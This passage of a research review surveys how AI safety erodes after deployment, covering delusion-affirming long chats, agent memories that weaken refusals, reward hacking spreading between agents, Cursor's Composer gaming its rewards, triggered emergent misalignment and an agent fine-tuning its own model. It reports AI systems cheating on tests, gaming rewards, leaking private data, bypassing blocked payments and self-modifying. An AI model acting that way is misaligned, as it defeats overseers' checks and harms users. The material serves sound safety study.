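Moore and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of context length from the effect of bad replies already in the context. They controlled for how often the same behaviour had appeared in earlier chatbot turns. With each additional 100 messages, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and inappropriate relationship behaviour, such as romantic attachment, by about 6, while attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4. Flattery and active help with harm did not change detectably. The model was therefore not merely repeating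 one kind of bad reply, but length alone may not explain the changes, because the added messages came from the same troubled conversations and contained the user's own delusional statements, which the model could also have learned from.

Newer models were not reliably safer on the main test. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed delusional behaviour in about 50% of their replies, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo on the same histories. GPT-5.4 showed it in only 15.6% and discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer made no statistically clear difference. The researchers deliberately picked harmful conversations, and the AI judge that scored the replies agreed with human labels only 78% of the time, so the percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating risk to the public.

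#### The same history in different models

Long context does not always make a model less safe. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models using a 116-turn conversation. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant wrote the chatbot's replies. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming to be conscious and helping Lee document evidence for his theory. The team sent each model 12 worrying messages with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Human raters scored the responses from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

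GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. At first it denied having emotions or consciousness, but after the full history it adopted the Anima persona and treated the simulation as real. Gemini 3 Pro also became significantly riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest score with no history, 1.65, and changed less. A short test would therefore have badly underestimated GPT-4o's risk, though it would have detected Grok's.

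Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew. They challenged Lee's beliefs more often or showed more concern for him, and they often apologised for the earlier replies attributed to them, which made the change less abrupt. A longer history can help because it contains more evidence that the user is ill. An odd message about a mirror might be fiction on its own, but it is much easier to recognise as a symptom after 116 turns. The models may also have rejected the history more easily because another model had written it, although Nicholls and colleagues did not test this.

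The study was limited to one invented conversation and, in nearly every condition, one response per message. The raters did not know which model they were scoring, but they did know how much history it had received. Still, all five models received the same conversation, and it made some models' replies safer and others' less safe, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in long contexts.

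#### Corrections that fade

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested whether a reminder in the middle of a conversation helps. The experiments tested mostly one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with AI-simulated users. Telling models to be honest or asking them to assess their own conduct made them push back, but they went back to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the original claims. The models correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they did not lack the necessary knowledge.

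Luthra favors the explanation that the model conditions on its own earlier agreement, which a brief correction cannot outweigh. This is plausible and fits the strong self-influence that Mehta and colleagues found, but Luthra did not test it, and the experiment was small. A similar pattern would appear if instructions lost influence with distance, since each new message pushes the reminder further back. A better test would replace the model's earlier validating replies with neutral ones and leave the user's messages unchanged.

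Repeating a false claim is not enough to change most replies. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeated a falsehood, such as a square having five sides, throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. A bare false statement gives a model little to elaborate on, whereas a delusional conversation develops a shared story, a relationship and a history of agreement.

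### Predicting when a conversation tips

Two physicists at George Washington University have proposed a formula for when a model's output will turn from good to bad. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represent each passage of the conversation by a vector P(i), taken from the model's activations. B is the average vector for a set of desirable sentences, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The dot product of two vectors, written P·B, is larger when they point in similar directions. The model should then produce n* desirable sentences before it tips:

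n* = Σ (P(i)·B − P(i)·D) · exp(P(i)·B / T) / [(B·D − B·B) · exp(B·B / T)]

T is a constant that depends on the model's attention mechanism, and n* rounds up to a whole number. The numerator adds up how far each passage leans towards the good answer, so a passage that leans towards the bad one brings the tipping point closer. If the total is negative, the model tips immediately. The denominator accounts for the model's own good sentences joining the context. If B·D is greater than B·B, even good sentences pull the model towards the bad answer, and it eventually tips. If B·D is smaller, good answers can remain stable.

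In the researchers' two-dimensional illustration, the tipping point is one sentence when two inserted passages lean towards the bad answer. With T set to 1, reversing the direction of those passages raises the tipping point to four sentences.

The formula has had only modest tests. It correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 combinations of prompts and small models (at most 410 million parameters), but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. Johnson and Huo's follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. None of these models had the safety tuning of a commercial chatbot. For ten commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo only argue that published failure patterns resemble the formula's behaviour, which is much weaker evidence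 than a forecast.

The most useful result comes from Johnson and Huo's analysis of 207,443 chatbot replies in real conversations, taken from the same collection of harmful chats that Mehta and colleagues used. A larger share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was associated with 4.7 times higher odds of an undesirable next reply, and an undesirable user message immediately beforehand with 2.7 times higher odds. Conversation length had almost no association of its own, with a factor of 1.04 and a margin of error that included no effect.

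This favours learning from the context over simple fatigue, and the researchers had posted the prediction eleven months before the data became public. However, the analysis used human-designed labels for messages, not the model's activations, so it does not test the formula directly. Johnson and Huo also overstate their case when they claim that no competing account fits. Some users and topics may produce bad replies throughout a conversation, in which case earlier bad content would predict later bad replies even if it did not influence them. Bad replies did cluster far more than chance would predict, but the correlation between one reply and the next was only 0.09.

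The studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the effect of length in *DelusionEval*. Moore and colleagues placed more of a troubled conversation before the same message, which added both tokens and troubling content. Johnson and Huo estimated the association with length after accounting for the share of bad content. Both results would make sense if the content of a long conversation matters more than its length. To settle this, researchers would have to place an equally long but harmless conversation before the same message.

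### Lost instructions and longer tasks

Other kinds of test provide better evidence that models lose track of instructions. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, in which models departed from a persona set in the system prompt within a few turns. Li and colleagues attribute this to "attention decay", a fall in the attention the model pays to the system prompt. Kim and colleagues produced compliance by using long stretches of mock Latin, which also suggests a cause other than learning from harmful examples, because the text was meaningless. However, their prompts contained a jailbreak, so the model may have lost track of its safety training while still following the jailbreak's instructions.

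Long agent tasks show the problem most directly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI wrote after temporarily pausing internal use of a long-running model, reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This is good evidence that forgetting contributed to the unwanted behaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures for the size of the effect, and it changed the safeguards around the model at the same time.

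OpenAI also notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Chance plays a similar role in *DelusionEval*. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the replies in the relevant histories. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the rate was 50.3%. They expected a drop because they had chosen conversations that went badly. Anyone who searches hundreds of thousands of messages for failures will find some replies that happened to be among the model's worse ones, and a user is likely to get more of these in a long conversation. In a live conversation, a bad reply also stays in the context and can influence what follows.

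An agent's repeated attempts also depend on one another. A blocked action usually returns an error message describing what failed, which helps the agent choose what to try next. The agent that moved money after a failed payment needed both the extra attempt and the information in the error. Multiplying a per-action failure rate by the length of a task can underestimate the risk, because each blocked attempt may make the next one more likely to succeed.

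## Habits carried across sessions and between agents

Starting a new session clears the context, so a conversation that has drifted stops affecting the model unless the product saved something from it. Agents with persistent memory save a lot, including lessons about how to do their work, so a habit from one task can resurface weeks later in another. When several agents share a memory or a folder of code, the habit can also appear in an agent that never did the original task.

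### How a memory becomes a demonstration

This kind of agent works in a cycle. It carries out a task and receives feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating. It then condenses the episode into a short note and stores it. When a new task arrives, a search picks out the notes that look most relevant, and the system adds them to the context. If x is the new task and M(x) is the set of retrieved notes, the agent's output y follows

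y ~ p(y | M(x), x, θ)

The weights θ stay fixed, so any lasting change in behaviour has to come from the notes. The notes act much like demonstrations because they show how the assistant dealt with earlier requests and, often, whether the approach worked.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* describes a simulated household agent that had stored a note saying that activating key components such as lighting can improve visibility. In a later task, the agent had to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved the note, cited it as a reason to light the candle first, and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. Two other notes, about locating objects and breaking tasks into steps, helped it plan the rest. Without the notes, the agent had responded safely. All three notes are harmless in themselves, but they cover only how to complete a task, not when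 to refuse one.

### Memories from coding and customer service

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether ordinary coding experience weakens refusal. They built an agent on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, and let it distil strategies from 50 software problems into memories over three rounds. They then gave it 160 requests for malware from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Without the memories, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With the memories in its context, it refused 54.4% and 20.6% succeeded. It did not refuse the remaining 25%, but its answers did not count as successful attacks.

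This is a very large drop, but the memories were not the only change to the prompt. The original prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. The new one also encouraged it to learn from earlier successful tasks and use their strategies. The comparison has only these two conditions, so some of the drop could come from that encouragement or from the prompt's extra length.

The same team looked for a subtler problem they call deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent repeats whatever earned good feedback in the past, even when it harms the customer or the company. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In customer service, a history that linked refunds with high ratings could lead a model to offer refunds nobody asked for. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro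 reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made this kind of mistake in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven models tested and Gemini the highest. Without the memories, no model made the mistake.

These rates are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise naturally, because the researchers wrote the memories by hand. The customer service prompt also defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90, so a literal reading of the instructions favored the refund. The experiment still shows that leading models will follow a misleading record of success when they have one.

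Shao and colleagues ran a customer service agent for 100 rounds with simulated customers to see whether it would build up such a record by itself. They tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe, so a safety check after 50 rounds would have missed the problem. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

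One agent and ten test queries are not much evidence, and the simulated feedback may have been badly skewed. Under the rater's prompt, as printed in the paper, a sales representative who lies about a product scores high and one who admits the product's limits scores low. An agent that learns from ratings like these will pick up bad habits even if its memory works perfectly.

### Memories of harmless tasks only

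*On Safety Risks* provides stronger evidence, because its agents gathered their own memories, all from harmless tasks. Seven models collected experience from 812 tasks on working replicas of shopping sites, forums and other websites, or from 269 simulated household chores. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests from three benchmarks and let them retrieve three memories at each step. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each agent carried out before and after it had memories.

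| Model | Browser requests | Other web requests | Household requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
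| Qwen3, 14 billion | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 comparisons showed a shift toward unsafe behavior. The browser benchmark has only 100 requests, so its individual figures are rough, and some of the changes on the other web requests are under two points. Still, chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

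In a second version, the agents kept adding notes while they worked, and the researchers tested them after every 10 or 20 steps. Safety fell early and then levelled off without recovering. In the longest run, which covered more than 800 steps, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's rate of unsafe behaviour on the web requests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This three-point rise is better evidence that the loss of safety persists than that it keeps growing.

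The study also separated the effect of the memories' content from that of their length by removing the memories and padding the system instructions to the same average length. With GPT-4o, the rate on browser requests was 37% before any memories, 51% with memories from the second version, and 38% with the padding. The other four models in this test showed much the same pattern. Retrieving more memories also made agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

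Human annotators read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either a general routine, such as opening something and putting an object inside, or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a flame. In up to 17% of the browser cases and 18% to 39% of the household ones, the notes had only helped the agent write its plan in the correct format, so it could carry out a harmful task it had previously failed to complete. The harm in these cases is just as real, but it comes from the agent's improved competence rather than reduced caution.

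Dai and Patel found that harmless demonstrations made Gemma and Llama less likely to comply with harmful requests, which may seem to conflict with these results. But their demonstrations showed an assistant answering questions, and appeared alongside harmful examples in the same prompt. The agents' notes contained only advice on getting things done, with no harmful examples to counteract. Because the agents read only about finished tasks, they had little evidence that stopping was ever an option.

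The researchers let GPT-4o and three other models collect experience from 50 harmful tasks alongside harmless ones. When the agents' notes on the harmful tasks described refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer legitimate ones. Notes about successfully completing the harmful tasks made the agents even less safe. Developers therefore cannot fix the problem simply by storing more refusals, and need more selective memory controls.

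### Tracing a failure to an update

Agents vary from one run to the next, so a higher failure rate after learning does not show which failures the learning caused. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to trace individual failures to an agent's own updates. It has 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. During the early tasks, the assistant can change its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its reusable tools. The researchers then freeze the assistant and give it new tasks, alongside a copy that never updated itself.

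A failure counts in the main results only if the updated assistant behaves unsafely, the copy behaves safely, and an AI judge links the failure to an earlier update. Every test task has a safe solution. A list of malware requests would miss most of the harms, such as sharing private information with the wrong person, presenting guesses as facts, or acting without approval.

In one sequence, an assistant running on Grok 4.3 wrote itself a permanent rule to include full member IDs and group numbers whenever it prepared insurance forms. The user later asked it to tell a friend that the user might be late for dinner, and to include her insurance and banking details. The assistant with the rule wrote a message with the user's insurance IDs, account number and bank balance. A copy without the rule responded safely. The request encouraged oversharing, but both assistants received it, so the difference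 between them is still informative.

Updated assistants failed 43.9% of 720 tests, while the copies failed none. The copies' zero is largely due to how Das and colleagues selected the tests. They searched for sequences that would produce this outcome, revising each test task up to five times to find a version that the updated assistant failed and the copy passed.

The full set of task versions that the search tried is a better guide. Updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the copies failed 833 (24%). Only the updated assistant failed in 514 pairs, and only the copy failed in 242, so an update may sometimes prevent a failure. Even the eight-point gap may overstate the effect of updating, since the search kept rewriting tasks to make the updated assistant fail. The benchmark shows that these failures happen and roughly how, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

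Updates to tools had the highest failure rate in the selected tests, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Das and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5 and found that the model overrode a safety limit it had set earlier in 39.2% of traces with updates, compared with 20.8% without them.

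The updated assistants also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%, which gives people a reason to accept some of this risk. Users may notice this improvement without realizing that the assistant has also become less careful.

### Planted memories

An attacker can use the same pathway by putting a harmful note in the agent's memory for the agent to retrieve during a later task. Das and colleagues cite research in which attackers did this through ordinary-looking conversations or content the agent found on the web. The attacker does not have to be present when the agent acts on the note.

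*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied planted ideas that agents pass on to each other. The researchers gave one of six coding agents a belief to promote and let it send messages to the others. They counted an agent as converted if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales.

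Most of the planted beliefs also spread poorly when they had to pass through an intermediate agent, and a short warning made agents almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". That seems fair, since they had to refine the messages over many generations to make them spread at all.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Bad habits can also pass between agents when nobody is trying to spread them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data.

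Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

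Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Because the records came from the teams' real submissions, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how tempting it was to cheat on their problems. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid gave agents a made-up record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

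| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

A single example produced most of the effect, unlike in the many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0, which needed dozens or hundreds. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

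#### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could influence an agent both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat even without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated anyway.

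A reviewer that catches a cheat but leaves it in the shared record solves only part of the problem. Warnings also work better before the system has accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. The effect is strong in the models that show it, but not every language model does.

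#### How far the habit travels

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest work, and none of the work was labelled. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

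The difference between 44% and 2% is less clear evidence of cause than the planted records, because the later cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would produce clusters of cheaters even without copying. Seeing honest teammates fail also led 14% of agents to cheat, compared with none when the record was empty. But the steady spread from one planted cheater fits the other experiments well.

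The habit was much weaker on new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. The written notes are the part of this experiment most like persistent memory, and little of the effect passed through them. More might pass through a memory that stored the cheating code itself.

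#### Other models and other cheats

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spread but a very different ranking of models. They trained small open models in a flawed testing system until the models learned to trick it, then showed the code those models wrote to 14 other models. After seeing ten examples of one trick, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

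In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, every OpenAI model was susceptible and the one Anthropic model was not. The two teams used different model versions and different cheats, so neither result supports a general ranking of companies. Even GPT-5.5 adopted a trick in up to 29.5% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could try again with the error messages in view. The tricks also spread through shared memory and through plans that one agent wrote for another to carry out.

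Hu and colleagues worked out when a trick should spread or die out as each agent learns from the one before. Let x(t) be the share of passing submissions that use the trick after t steps. While this share is small,

x(t+1) ≈ R · x(t), where R = kθ₁/u₀

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the probability that it adopts the trick when exactly one of them contains it, and u₀ is the probability that it solves the task honestly when none do. The trick spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

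In an invented example, k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.08. On easy tasks with u₀ = 0.8, R is 0.5 and the share of tricks halves at each step, while on hard tasks with u₀ = 0.2, R is 2 and the share doubles. Honest solutions hold the trick back because they fill the record with better examples. The formula assumes that agents pick examples at random and that they never invent the trick themselves. Vaid's lone cheaters show that the second assumption does not always hold.

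The prediction fits what Hu and colleagues observed. Correct work generally diluted the tricks across the full set of tasks, but some tricks persisted or spread on hard tasks. In one chain of Gemini agents, comments justifying the trick also appeared in the code and became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

### From simulations to products

Most of these experiments probably overstate how often a deployed product would fail. Vaid gave agents a test they could not pass honestly, Das and colleagues searched for failures, and Shao and colleagues wrote misleading histories by hand. In ordinary work, an honest solution usually succeeds and leaves a good example. Large groups of cooperating agents are also uncommon. Anthropic describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy" and reports that agents struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers.

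The simulations also leave out some risks. A product may gather memories for years, whereas the longest simulation ran for only 800 steps. Das and colleagues let each assistant change only one part of itself, but a commercial agent might change its instructions, memory and tools together. None of these experiments followed a commercial product's memory through months of real use, so the failure rate in such products is still unknown. A company that stores such memories could estimate it by running the same test requests with and without real users' notes.

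Cheating has already spread between agents in less artificial settings. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, to study how they would collaborate. One agent discovered a way to fool the grader that nobody had planted, and within 27 minutes other agents had picked it up from their shared library. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

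Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) traces a more serious incident to a group of OpenAI agents cheating on a cybersecurity test. The incident began in an evaluation, not a product, but it happened outside a simulation. It is good evidence that cheating by groups of agents can have real consequences, but weaker evidence about memory, because a group can coordinate without copying a stored example.

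Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising in context could be correlated across copies of a model. If a thousand copies read the same misleading note, they may all make the same mistake at once. Averaging over many independent test runs would hide this correlation, because the runs would not share a memory.

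## Updates to the weights after release

A saved note can outlast a session, but the model that reads it still has the weights it had at release. Further training changes those weights, so it could change how the model responds to any context.

An update changes the model's weights, so it remains after the conversations that led to it are deleted. If all users share one copy of the model, the update also affects people who contributed nothing to the training data. Someone can search a memory file for a bad instruction, but engineers mostly have to test an updated model to find out what the update did. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since. Removing one harmful behavior and keeping the rest of what the model learned is much harder.

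### Three ways to learn from use

*Periodic fine-tuning* is the slowest method. The developer collects conversations and ratings, selects some as training examples, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* emphasises that training and use stay separate in this arrangement, so the model isn't learning while people talk to it.

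*Reinforcement learning from live feedback* shortens the cycle to hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses it for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

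0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model's expected reward is therefore higher if it makes a suggestion when p is above 25% and stays silent when p is below 25%. The training algorithm makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised ones less probable. It needs examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

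*Test-time training* changes the weights while the model is handling a request. The system takes a few training steps on the prompt or a few related examples, generates an answer with the adjusted weights, then discards them. It often uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the standard form of test-time training, the changes are as temporary as what a model learns from its context.

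### Which products do this

S&P Global (2026) reports that deployed generative AI products generally don't change their weights while answering. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe learning in context and from stored memory as already widely used, and weight changes in response to experience after release as a subject of research. They don't count new versions that a company chooses to release as changes of this kind, though some companies train these versions on live data.

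Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, is the clearest example of updating weights after release. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the version trained on users' choices made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. By these figures, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the gain came mainly from showing fewer suggestions that users would reject.

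The company has since extended the approach to Composer, its programming agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs a set of tests before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with real users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

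Even Composer does not learn during a conversation. Each update is a new release, which Cursor can reject. But five hours leaves little time for safety testing, and the only test Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this second behavior through monitoring and changed the reward, which stopped the rate of edits from collapsing.

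Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is an advantage over simulated tests, but it protects users only from failures they can see and dislike. For example, a user who wanted malware would be satisfied with a model that supplied it.

OpenAI had a related problem with a slower kind of update in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o whose training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, but the model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said the ratings had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

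### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known early case of a chatbot that failed after public release. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote in the company's apology that the team had tested Tay under a range of conditions but had overlooked the weakness that a group of users exploited in a coordinated attack.

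Microsoft's chatbot Tay is poor evidence about weight updates because the company never published a full account of how it learned. Users may have partly retrained it into a racist, as people often say, since Microsoft advertised it as getting smarter the more people chatted with it. But some of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Others could have come from stored phrases, a change in the weights, or text Tay already had. The case is still good evidence that the public can defeat a developer's tests very quickly.

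Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* raises the same worry about current models. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users might eventually make it forget its earlier training. Fine-tuning experiments give some support to the second possibility.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained safety-tuned models on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies. The share of replies with the worst score rose from about 5% to over 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to between 16% and 19% in a small Llama 2 chat model. Deliberately harmful training data weakened safety far more, and ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's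 refusals.

These models are old, and the researchers chose the training data and settings themselves. A company that fine-tunes on usage data can mix in safety examples and test the result. Still, the experiment showed that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Shallow safety tuning would help explain this, because a little training towards helpful openings could be enough to override it.

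Shao and colleagues studied models that generate their own training material, which gives developers less chance to check it. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. In another, AgentGen, it creates simulated environments and planning tasks. Every model they tested became less safe after this training, on benchmarks covering harmful questions, malware requests and agent tasks. The team also trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually throughout.

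Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from pretrained models without the usual post-training. They had less safety tuning to lose, so their decline is weak evidence of how well such tuning survives. The AgentGen model is better evidence because it started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama with full post-training.

SEAgent is a computer-use agent that practises on tasks built around its recent failures. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

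Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training after its self-training. Its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before self-training. A longer or better-designed round might do more, but developers can't assume that a quick correction will restore the original behaviour.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Training can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to the data. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a harmless example in which rewarding a "nerdy" conversational personality made a model more likely to talk about goblins.

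The serious version is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't disclose them to the user. The resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice in response to ordinary questions. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% of its answers were misaligned.

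The lower number is probably the better estimate of how far the problem spreads, and neither number comes from a product in normal use. But a developer who tested this model only on programming would have found the insecure code and missed its problems in other areas.

In another version, the team trained the model to write insecure code only when a specific trigger appeared in the request. The model's broader misalignment then appeared only with the trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked the model many ordinary questions and concluded that the update was safe.

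### An agent that retrained its own model

Developers usually decide when a model's weights change, but in an experiment by the security company Irregular, an agent made that decision. The company's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes the experiment, in which one openly available model powered both a programming agent and an application the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented database language and got every test query wrong.

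The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent worked out that the model was at fault, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. That version then ran both the application and future copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, though they often failed to complete the update. Irregular also demonstrated that such an update could train sensitive information into the model, which later reproduced it, and could remove a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that used the shared model.

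The researchers gave the agent everything it needed, including permission to deploy, so the experiment is not evidence of how often this happens in real companies. Still, a developer could end up with online learning unintentionally by giving a maintenance agent too much access.

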